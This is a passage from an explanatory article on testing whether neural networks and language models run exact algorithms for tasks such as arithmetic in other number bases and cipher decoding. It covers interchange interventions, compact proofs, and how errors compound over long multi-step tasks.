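During training, accuracy rose in jumps and levelled off at the same values in every base. Each jump came when a network learned a new class of inputs with the same k and h. The network then got nearly all inputs in that class right, but still got nearly all inputs in the unlearned classes wrong. For example, the base-11 network was right on at least 96% of inputs that take one or two up-steps and a single halving, and on fewer than 1% of all other inputs.

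Half of all odd numbers take one up-step, a quarter take two, and so on, and the halvings follow the same pattern. The share of inputs with a given k and h is therefore 1/2^(k + h). A network that has learned only the case k = h = 1 gets a quarter of all inputs right, which is the score in base 3. If it has learned every case in which k + h is at most 5, its score is:

| Up-steps | Halvings it can handle | Right, as a share of all inputs | Wrong, as a share of all inputs |
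|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 46.9% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 21.9% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 5 or more | none | 0% | 6.3% |
| All | | 81.25% | 18.75% |

This is one of the levels at which the networks' accuracy plateaued. A network at that level is almost certain to be right on 7 or 9 and wrong on 31, which takes five up-steps, so 81% is not its chance of being right on any particular number.

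The test results for the base 15 and base 17 networks show the same thing. Each network got about 82% of the same 100,000 inputs right. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 3,200 inputs. Both were wrong on 16,955, and exactly one was wrong on only 2,048.

### Correct arithmetic with the wrong loop length

Most of the wrong answers follow a rule. The base-9 network can do up to four halvings after a single up-step. Take 21, which needs five:

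21 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

The base-9 network should stop one halving early and answer 2, based on the pattern of its errors. In most odd bases, around 70% of wrong answers were exactly the right answer multiplied by a power of two. These errors are easy to spot because they are even, while the right answer is always odd. In base 27, a quarter of all the network's answers were even.

Even-base networks made a slightly different mistake. In an even base, the last digit shows whether a number is odd, and every answer in training was odd. These networks learned to end their answers on an odd digit, so they often gave an odd number very close to twice the right answer. In base 26, most of these answers differed from the doubled value by exactly 1, 13 or 169, which are powers of half the base.

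When a number needed more up-steps than the network had learned, the network made a similar error. It usually did as many up-steps as it could, then halved once. Overall, Charton and Narayanan estimate that in more than 90% of failures, the network calculated correctly but used the wrong loop lengths.

These errors are better evidence of a procedure than the accuracy alone, because storing separate answers or guessing from surface patterns would not explain answers that are wrong by exactly a factor of two. The networks also learned the arithmetic for each new class at once, as if they already had the general formula and needed only the right k and h. But they never learned to run the loops for as long as necessary. Even the base-24 network, which made only 243 errors in 100,000, was always wrong when a number took eleven or more up-steps, as about one odd number in a thousand does. By the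 definition used here, it had something close to an exact procedure for the classes it had learned, but no exact procedure for all odd numbers.

It is unclear how the odd-base networks sort numbers by their binary endings. Charton and Narayanan first suspected that the networks convert the whole number to binary, but took the failed conversion tests as a refutation. Those tests make a full conversion unlikely, but a network with 81% accuracy needs to recognise only the last few bits. The conversion test counted an answer as correct only if every bit, up to 40, was right, so a network that got only the last few right would have failed.

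Another experiment shows that such a test can be misleading. The researchers trained networks to output only k and h, which looks easier than the full calculation. The odd-base networks never exceeded 25% accuracy, because they always answered 1 and 1. Yet the same kind of network could do the full calculation for many other values of k and h. The researchers' explanation is that training provides little push towards anything better, because answering 1 and 1 gets at least one of the two numbers right three quarters of the time.

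When the researchers made large values of k more common in training, the odd-base networks scored close to zero. They seem to need many easy cases before they can learn the harder ones.

### Language models adding in unfamiliar bases

A language model asked to work in another base must use weights that it learned mostly from decimal text. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked four models to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16, and named the base in the prompt. In base 9, for example, 48 + 25 is 74, because 8 + 5 is thirteen, or one nine and four, so the units digit is 4 and 1 carries over. A model that ignored the instruction and added in decimal would answer 73.

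GPT-4, the strongest of the four, got these percentages right:

| Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| With written steps | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| With steps and 16 solved examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 could follow instructions about which base to use. When Wu and colleagues asked for the number after a given one, it was right at least 90% of the time in every base. It did worst in bases 9 and 11, even though they are the closest to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so their advantage resembles that of rot-13 over less common shifts.

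Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have some general skill but often rely on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. As with shift ciphers, the drop in accuracy doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked a general method. Column addition uses single-digit sums, and a model that has memorised those in decimal has to do an extra, error-prone step in base 9, turning thirteen into one nine and four. (When Gemma 2 left decimal sums uncorrected in base 8, as described earlier, it was missing this same step.)

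The researchers also tested longer numbers. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, its accuracy on four-digit sums was 83.4% in base 10, but 24.0% in base 8 and 14.6% in base 9. Accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 as the numbers got longer, which the researchers took as a sign of memorisation. If they are right, the model can hardly have memorised whole sums, since there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. It may have memorised single-digit sums and carries, much more reliably in base 10 than in the other bases.

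Sixteen solved examples raised the model's accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88% without changing its weights, which suggests that much of the missing skill was already in the model. The gains then levelled off, and giving only one example lowered accuracy in bases 11 and 16.

### Newer models

By 2025, at least some tests of this kind had become too easy. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested four OpenAI models on number puzzles in various bases, using the letters A to D as symbols in one version and randomly chosen tokens in another. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every puzzle in both versions. The paper reports only one pass or fail per base for each version, so its results can't reveal a small error rate.

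Models can still struggle with unfamiliar notation. *KhatianDoc* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali land records, gave models a string of traditional symbols and a base-16 rule for converting it to a decimal number. The models' errors were between 0.40 and 0.42, worse than the mean error of 0.24 they would have had by always answering with the average value, 0.39. The paper concludes that they have no competence at base-16 arithmetic.

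That claim seems too strong. In 2023, GPT-4 could already add in base 16 most of the time when the digits were familiar. If none of the true values is negative, a model that always answered 0 would have a mean error of 0.39, close to the models' scores, so many of their answers may have been too small. Trouble reading the symbols could lead to such answers even if the models had no trouble with base 16.

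Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, found a similar problem in ordinary arithmetic. The models' accuracy fell substantially when they wrote the same numbers in scripts or formats that are rare in training data. Giving the models solved examples, or a list of which symbol stands for which digit, greatly narrowed the gap. In those cases the models could do the calculation but had trouble reading the input.

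Scores for individual bases are scarce for the leading models of 2026. The most recent arithmetic test, in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used eight smaller reasoning models with public weights. The models added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in bases 7 and 10, with 32 attempts at each problem.

Repeated attempts can distinguish two kinds of failure that produce the same accuracy on the first attempt. Suppose two models each get 50% of base-7 sums right the first time. One has an even chance on every sum, so it will almost certainly get each of them right at least once in 32 tries. The other, like the Collatz networks, always solves the same half and never the rest, so extra attempts don't help. Liu and colleagues found that models with similar first-attempt accuracy could differ widely in how many problems they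 eventually solved.

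## Tests of whether a network runs a proposed algorithm

Running a model repeatedly on the same problems can show which ones it never solves, but not how it solves the others. A claim that a network decodes shift ciphers by subtracting the key from each letter, for example, is easiest to test with inputs on which other methods would fail. Stronger tests involve withholding part of the rule during training, changing values inside the network, or using the weights to prove a minimum accuracy.

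### Inputs that other methods would get wrong

Nonsense strings rule out recall of whole words, and they also cover the alphabet better than English does, since J, Q, X and Z are rare in ordinary words. On average, it takes about 100 random letters, or 15 seven-letter strings, for every letter to appear, so testing every letter at all 25 shifts takes several hundred strings.

Random inputs can still miss a systematic but rare failure, such as the five-digit adder's trouble with long chains of nines. For a shift cipher, the wrap-around is the case to test. When decoding rot-1, only A wraps, so a network that never learned to wrap would still decode 76% of random seven-letter strings correctly, but it would fail on every string containing an A.

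Results on long inputs are harder to interpret. A letter-by-letter method should work as well on 70 letters as on seven, but, as with Base64, even a small error rate per letter spoils many long outputs. Transformers also often fail on inputs longer than those in their training data, and this may be due more to how they track position than to the rule they apply to each item. Failure on long inputs is therefore only weak evidence against a reusable method, though success is good evidence for one. No choice of inputs can show whether a network subtracts or uses a complete letter table.

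### Withholding part of the rule

A network might also answer new questions by interpolating between similar training examples. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested small transformers on a task where interpolation gives the wrong answer. The transformers had to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at every step. Under the main rule, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

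Three cells can form eight patterns. Gray hid one of them by switching off the training signal wherever it occurred, so the network was never given the right output for that pattern. It got only indirect feedback, because a wrong value at a hidden cell causes errors in later predictions at cells where the signal is on.

Suppose the hidden pattern is 110, which should give 0:

| Cells that differ from 110 | Patterns | Output |
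|---|---|---|
| One | 010, 100, 111 | 1 |
| Two | 000, 011, 101 | 0 |
| Three | 001 | 1 |

A method that votes by similarity gives the closest patterns at least as much weight as the more distant ones. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, the vote in favour of the correct answer is

3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃

This can't be positive when w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0. Gray proved similar results for nearest-neighbour methods, several smoother forms of interpolation and decision trees. These methods all scored 0% on the raw patterns. A random forest (a set of decision trees) served as one baseline and received the same sequences and training signal as the transformer. It got every visible pattern right but at most 0.4% of the hidden ones.

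The transformer recovered the hidden pattern in 8 of 80 runs after 50 passes through the data. Longer training succeeded in 47 of 60 runs on the patterns that had failed at first. Success depended on the indirect clue. With a wider rule that had 32 patterns, 8 of them hidden, all ten runs succeeded when the training signal could flow back through four predicted steps. When the network predicted only one step, it got 63% of the hidden cells right, about the same as always giving the most common answer.

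This excludes interpolation between similar patterns, but not a table. A network using a table with eight entries could also recover the missing one by adjusting it until the later rows came out right. Gray fitted a formula with eight coefficients to two perfect networks and found the odd-or-even rule in it. But eight coefficients can reproduce any function of eight patterns, so the fit describes only the networks' answers, not how they computed them. Gray accepts this limit and claims only that the networks compute the function. The study also doesn't show that large language models learn rules this way from ordinary text.

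In a second experiment, the network received numbers linked by an unknown pair of operations, such as XOR followed by OR, and had to identify the pair and apply it to a new number. There were 49 possible pairs, and training left out one at a time. On the four held-out pairs that Gray studied closely, the network got between 28% and 73% of the answers right, while the interpolation baselines got at most 18%. Without written intermediate steps, the network got only 6% to 33% right.

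A similar test for ciphers would leave some letter-shift pairs out of training. Suppose a network has never seen Q under rot-12, which decodes to E. The closest examples are P and R under rot-12, which give D and F, and Q under rot-11 and rot-13, which give F and D. Copying any of these answers would be wrong, but averaging their positions in the alphabet gives E. Subtraction changes smoothly from one letter to the next, so a network could pass this test by interpolating. Gray chose a rule based on odd and even numbers partly to avoid this problem.

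### Swapping the key inside the network

Interventions test whether a network uses the intermediate values that the algorithm requires. Researchers state this claim precisely with causal abstraction, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes in three parts. The first is the algorithm, written as a graph of variables in which each depends on earlier ones. For a shift cipher, the variables are the ciphertext letter c, the key k and the decoded letter. The second is a map from the network's internal states to values of those variables. The third is the condition that changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the corresponding state in the network.

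To check the condition, researchers use interchange interventions. These are activation patches for which the algorithm predicts the result in advance. The researcher runs the network on an input x, replaces the state that should hold a variable with the state from another input x′, and compares the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap. The share of pairs on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy:

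share of pairs (x, x′) where N(x, h ← h(x′)) = A(x, k ← k(x′))

N is the network, A is the algorithm, h is the state that should hold the key, and the arrow means "replaced by".

Take a model that decodes FDW under rot-3 as CAT. The researcher first runs it on EPH under rot-1, which decodes to DOG, and records the state that seems to hold the key. The researcher then runs it on FDW under rot-3 again, but with that state in place of the original one. The key should now be 1 instead of 3, and FDW shifted back by one is ECV. The result depends on how the model decodes:

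| How the model decodes | Expected output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Subtracts the key from each letter | ECV |
| Uses a letter table for each shift, selected by the key | ECV |
| Recalls FDW as a whole string | CAT, or a failure |
| Reads the letters unreliably and favours real words | A word close to ECV, such as ECU, an old French coin |
| Copies an answer stored in the swapped state | DOG |

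The donor should have a different plaintext from the original. If both decoded to CAT, a state that carried the whole answer would be hard to distinguish from one that carried only the key.

An output of ECV would count strongly against a word-level heuristic, but it would not show whether the network subtracts or uses a set of letter tables. The researcher could test this with keys between and beyond the familiar ones. A network with tables for only a few common shifts would fail when the swap set the key to 17. If the network represents keys as angles, turning the state for rot-3 one step further round the circle should produce rot-4 and decode FDW to BZS. Separate tables need not be arranged in that order. Disabling a single step or table entry, as described at the start, would provide further evidence.

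One successful swap from rot-3 to rot-1 is not enough to show that the network runs the algorithm, because rot-1 is a familiar shift and no letter in FDW wraps around the alphabet under either key. The ciphertext A tests the wrap-around, since the swap should change the answer from X to Z. There are 25 × 24 = 600 ways to replace one shift with another, and each should work on many letters.

Researchers also need to test nonsense words, because a model might produce a familiar word even after misreading a letter. The earlier swap from rot-3 to rot-5 should turn CAT into AYR, but a model that knows the town of Ayr might give that answer without decoding every letter correctly. The researcher can also run the ECV test in reverse, from ECV to CAT. If the model produces CAT more reliably than ECV, the output prior is probably helping.

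A failed swap is harder to interpret, because attention may already have copied the key to another position by the middle layers. Replacing the original state would then have no effect even if the model used subtraction. The swap may also create a combination of states that never occurs in normal use. Still, swaps can show that a probe is misleading. In the experiments with number bases, probes could read a quotient at one position, but swapping the state there changed only which digit the network reported.

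### Checking each step of an explanation

An interchange test usually compares final answers, so it can miss mistakes in the middle of an explanation. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, proposed four axioms that also check the intermediate steps. They write the explanation as a program whose steps match parts of the network. They also need translators in both directions, one from activations to the program's symbols and one back again. The axioms are:

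- **Prefix equivalence:** after any number of steps from the start, the program and the network hold the same symbols.
- **Component equivalence:** each step of the program, given the network's own state, produces the symbols that the network produces next.
- **Prefix replaceability:** replacing the first steps of the network with the program's doesn't change the final answer.
- **Component replaceability:** replacing a single step doesn't change the final answer.

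Each axiom may fail on a small share of inputs, ε. The checks on whole sequences of steps are necessary because errors add up.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For example, setting x₁ to true makes "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" true. Their formulas had ten bracketed clauses like these and up to five variables. The network classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

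In the proposed explanation, the first layer parses the formula into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons check the formula against the 32 possible ways to set five variables, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of them is strongly active. This brute-force method works only because there are so few variables.

The first step passed the equivalence check on every test formula when "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" were counted as the same clause. Replacing that layer with the program's list of clauses changed about 4% of the final answers.

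The neurons were harder to describe. Palumbo and colleagues compared a simple description, in which each neuron responds to any assignment in a certain set, with decision trees that allow more complicated conditions.

| Error rate (ε) | Simple description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Program and neurons disagree | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answer changes when the program replaces the layers | 0.29% | 1.28% |

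The simple description was worse at predicting what the neurons did but preserved more of the network's answers, so a test of the answers alone would have favoured it.

Translating the program's output back into activations also needed some adjustment. When the program marked a neuron as active, the researchers set its activation to 2, well above the 0.5 threshold they used to read it. Without this boost, replacing the layers changed 13.5% of answers under the simple description and 24.9% under the decision trees. The good replacement scores therefore depend partly on the translation step.

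They also applied the axioms to the trigonometric account of addition modulo 113. The account passed perfectly when they treated intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the calculation. When they instead rounded the values from the angle-addition step to one decimal place, the program and the network disagreed on every input. The account therefore describes the role of these values much better than their exact size.

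### Turning an explanation into a proof

All the tests so far use a sample of inputs, but a proof can cover every input in a fixed range. The simplest proof runs the network on every input in that range. This requires no understanding of how the network works, but it soon becomes impossible as the range grows. A compact proof uses an explanation of the network to cover the same inputs with much less computation.

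The proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The proof has to use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

In the earlier example with angles, which used frequencies 1, 5 and 7, C still had the highest total as long as no total was off by more than 0.69. The totals depend only on how far a candidate is from the right answer, so the same limit works for every letter and shift. If we can prove from the weights that a real network stays within this limit, the network must be right for all 650 combinations, but it is difficult to prove this without running all 650.

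Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 tiny transformers that had to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks gave more attention to larger numbers and copied the one that received the most. On average, increasing a number by 1 multiplied its attention by about 3.4, so when attention was split between 20 and 21, 21 received 77% of it.

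There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on the explanation to different degrees. These are some of the average results:

| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
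| The same without a technique for tightening the bound | 2 million | 34.9% |

The simplified inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on all the simplified versions of an input, it must be right on the input itself. Checking only the simplified inputs greatly reduces the number of cases and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

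The last two rows concern the same networks and take about the same amount of work, but one guarantee is twice as high as the other. A low guarantee may therefore reflect a weak proof instead of a wrong explanation. A high guarantee doesn't show understanding, since running the network on every input gives the best one possible. An explanation should be judged by how much accuracy it can guarantee for a given amount of work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this reason, because they measure accuracy and simplicity together.

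Small errors were the main obstacle to the proof. Gross and colleagues could simplify the network's attention scores with little loss, but they lost much more when they simplified each of the matrices behind those scores. Because they didn't know how the errors would combine, they had to assume that all of them added up in the same harmful direction. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. This problem would probably be much worse in a network with dozens of layers.

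### Later proofs and weaker guarantees

Compact proofs can also help researchers choose between rival explanations. Two teams had proposed different algorithms for networks that combine rearrangements of objects (such as swapping the first two and then reversing the whole row). Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, could not get a useful guarantee from either explanation. They found structure that both teams had missed and proposed an account that combined the two. For rearrangements of five objects, this account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, with a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every input. For the other networks, either the explanation or the proof was not good enough.

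Guarantees for larger models tend to reveal less about algorithms. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) produced certificates for parts of models with up to three billion parameters. Each certificate shows that a replacement with the same weights faithfully copies part of the model on chosen prompts, but it doesn't show what that part computes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers stronger guarantees for circuits over whole ranges of inputs, but it depends on verification tools that can't yet handle the leading models.

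Even tiny networks can be hard to explain fully. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents them as tests for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely.

*Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), a talk about these networks, proposes a target that is easier than a proof. A researcher should be able to estimate a network's average error from its weights alone, at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs with the same amount of compute. *AlgZoo* says that doing this for one network with 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough". A model that decodes ciphers has billions of parameters, so a compact proof of how it decodes them is a long way off.

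### When too many explanations pass

More than one explanation can pass these tests. Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited by Sutter and colleagues, found that many algorithms can match the same network. Sometimes the choice between them matters little. For example, a state that holds k also determines 26 − k, so an interchange test would accept both "subtract k" and "add 26 − k".

The problem is more serious when the explanations describe different mechanisms. If two incompatible explanations both pass a test, passing it can't show that the network uses either one. Additional swaps can help if the explanations predict different behavior for some intermediate value, as the Clock and the Pizza did for modular addition. When no such difference is known, it is safer to claim only that the network computes a certain function and that certain states affect its output.

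Sutter and colleagues raised a more fundamental objection. Causal abstraction requires a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, but the definition doesn't limit how complicated that map can be. They proved that, without such a limit, any network can match any algorithm under two fairly weak assumptions. The assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that the rest of the network can produce every output from some internal state.

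A sufficiently flexible map can then do the decoding itself. Suppose a network has never learned to decode ciphers, but its internal state still encodes the ciphertext FDW and the key 3. The map can read both from that state. When the researcher changes the key to 1, the map computes ECV and produces an internal state that makes the network output it. The network appears to pass the FDW test, although the map did the subtraction.

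Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used language models with random weights and the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although the models had learned nothing.

The standard reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the internal state and pick out directions in it but can't do a complicated calculation. The theorem no longer applies under this limit, so a successful swap is again evidence about the network. A linear map can still find a key that the network stores as an angle, because the angle's sine and cosine need only two directions. A linear map can fit by accident when there are many activations and few examples, so researchers should also test it on letters and keys not used to fit it.

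A test limited to linear maps may miss information that the network stores in another form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store symbols in a clearly nonlinear form. It found no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. Using only linear maps is therefore reasonable for now, but it still rests on an assumption about how networks store information.

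Another safeguard is to run the same test on an untrained network, as with the probes for number bases. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so the complexity of the map may be evidence of what a network has learned. They don't know of a principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

Compact proofs avoid part of this problem. A network with random weights decodes almost nothing correctly, so no explanation of it can yield a valid proof of high accuracy. But two different explanations might lead to equally good proofs.

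### Networks with a known program

Researchers can also test the methods themselves on networks whose algorithm they already know. Tracr builds such networks by compiling a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention and feed-forward layers.

For shift ciphers, a researcher could compile one network that subtracts the key and another that uses a letter table for each shift. The key swap should turn CAT into ECV in both. A method for telling subtraction from table lookup would have to identify each network correctly.

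*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) argues that networks with circuits known by construction are the clearest established source of correct answers for checking methods that look for circuits. But these compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, which may combine an exact procedure with memorised answers or spread one calculation over many redundant parts. A method that works on compiled networks could therefore still fail on a trained language model.

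Some researchers therefore try instead to recover a program from a trained network. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Huang and colleagues rewrote trained transformers as RASP programs and used interventions to find a small part of each program that was enough for the task. They recovered readable programs from small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages.

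## How far usually-right decoding can be trusted

Someone who pastes a ciphertext into a chatbot usually cares only whether the answer is right, not how the network decoded it. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee that it is, because a model may fail every time on the same few strings, as the Collatz networks did on numbers that needed too many steps.

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes a stricter measure, the zero-error horizon, which is the largest n for which a model solves every problem up to size n, with a fixed prompt and no randomness in its choice of tokens. For multiplication, the size of a problem is the larger of the two numbers. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, got 98.6% of all products up to 99 × 99 right, but its zero-error horizon was 42. The 32-billion-parameter version had the same accuracy and a horizon of 33. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, told to answer with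 only the number, got every product up to 126 × 126 right, but gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82.

This is a guarantee inside its range, because someone has run every case, but it holds only for one prompt. The range of Qwen2.5-14B varied from 26 to 43 across five wordings of the question. The number of cases also grows quickly, and faster for ciphers than for products. A researcher could run all 439,400 cases for three-letter strings under 25 shifts, but seven-letter strings make about 200 billion.

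Sato also thinks that larger models rely more on an algorithm. The share of wrong products that were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, rose from 58% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 90% in the largest, which would fit models that did long multiplication and made carrying errors. But GPT-J's sums were often off by ten with no clear link to carrying, so this pattern could also come from a network that computes the last digit and the rough size of the answer separately.

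### How small errors add up

If each step of a task is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model that misreads one letter in 1,000 will make at least one mistake in nearly two thirds of 1,000-letter messages, which are about 200 words long in English.

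Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that is 99.9% accurate has an even chance of completing 693. The two models would score almost the same on a short test, even though the second can work ten times as long.

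The damage from an error depends on the task. In a shift cipher, each letter is decoded independently, so the faulty 1,000-letter messages contain fewer than two wrong letters on average. An autokey cipher uses the decoded message as part of the key, so one wrong letter causes more errors later in the message. In a calculation where each step starts from the previous result, a single error usually ruins the final answer. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gives the exact failure rate when a mistake can't be undone as 1 − (1 − q)^K, for K steps with error rate q per step. For any constant q above zero, this rate approaches 100% as the number of steps grows.

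Real errors are rarely independent, and correlation can move these figures in either direction. Suppose a model misreads 1% of the letters in one message in ten and makes no errors in the rest. It gets 99.9% of letters right overall, and about 90% of 1,000-letter messages will be perfect, compared with 37% if errors were independent. But the bad messages will have about ten errors each, and decoding them again may well produce the same errors. If one mistake makes the next more likely, long runs will fail more often than the model's accuracy on the first few steps suggests.

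### Errors that read well

Random misreadings are easy to spot in English. A reader who sees "the meetjng is at noon" in a decoded message notices the error and can probably repair it. A model that favours likely text usually repairs such errors correctly. When it gets one wrong, the result is another real word or name, such as GPT-4's "Annabeth" for "Annathon", and a reader who sees only the output has no reason to doubt it. Favouring likely text can therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to find. Wrong digits are just as hard to spot, since 14 May is as plausible as 15 May.

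The preference helps least with account numbers, passwords and encryption keys, where hardly any value is more likely than another. A single wrong character can make one of these strings useless, and a reader can't catch it by eye. The key that Gemini garbled, for example, still looked like a key. Even at the 99.6% accuracy per character that Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed when decoding random strings from Base64, about one 32-character identifier in eight would contain an error. The last digit of some identifiers, such as bank card numbers, can be used to detect any single wrong digit, but many keys and passwords have no such protection.

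Longer tasks can hide errors in a similar way. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes failures in which an AI system makes a small mistake early, reuses the faulty result as if it were correct, and ends with an output that is self-consistent but wrong.

### Chains of exact steps

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They argued that compounding errors might be a basic limit of transformers. They drew each calculation as a graph of intermediate values and compared it with the steps that the models wrote. Errors from doing a step correctly on an already wrong value were usually more common than errors in the step itself, so the models could do single steps but not chain them reliably.

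A model could also get a value right despite deriving it wrongly. In multiplications of a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size absent from the training examples, 82.3% of correct final answers came with at least one error in the written steps. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised these products. Similarly, GPT-4 could probably produce its rot-13 answers from memory as well as by decoding the text.

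They also proved a limit. Suppose a model makes an error with probability ε at each step and has at most a probability c of landing back on the right value after an error. As the number of steps grows, its chance of a correct result falls towards a ceiling of

c / (c + ε)

With ε = 0.001 and c = 0.00001, the ceiling is about 1%. The proof is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on c being small. If a checking step repaired one error in ten, c would be 0.1 and the ceiling would be 99%.

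Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks because they can't plan them or because they make mistakes carrying them out. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so there was nothing to plan. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of still having a perfect record by turn 15. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. Most of the errors came from having to keep the total up to date as well.

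Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, partly because of earlier mistakes in the conversation. The more wrong totals the researchers put into the conversation history, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. A model trained to continue text will apparently continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not, even when every earlier total was wrong.

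Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one reply. Without it, the largest models tested couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers from the dictionary. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176 numbers while getting at least 80% of totals right, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one error in 10,000 steps.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested a model on a task where a nearly correct answer counts as wrong. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 32-character fingerprint. They split the calculation's 64 rounds into 196 calls to small programs that did the arithmetic exactly. The model only had to call the programs in order and copy four large numbers from one call to the next.

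With the provider the researchers mainly used, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint got it right. Another 71 sessions produced none, but these include test runs that the researchers stopped early, and they describe all the counts as provisional. Independent slips at a rate of one in 400 calls would explain 21 out of 34, but the slips were not all independent. Seven runs, all unsuccessful, jumped from round 39 to round 48. Someone who knew only the average error rate would not have predicted that so many runs would skip the same eight rounds.

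### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) expected the model to make mistakes and built a system that allowed for them. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

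They made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the new position. A program collected answers to the same prompt until one of them was k votes ahead of all the others. If a single sample is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the winner is right with probability

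1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

At p = 0.999, roughly the accuracy Meyerson and colleagues measured, the chance of a perfect run with one sample per move is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. They required a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

The formula assumes that samples fail independently, and some did not. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the first two votes should both be wrong on about one move in the whole run. The researchers found far more such moves when they accepted every reply, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Discarding very long or badly formatted replies, where the model had got confused, removed many of the shared errors.

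An earlier check was too small to reveal a rare group of moves on which the model tends to fail repeatedly. The researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and no move went wrong both times, but each run would have contained only about ten errors.

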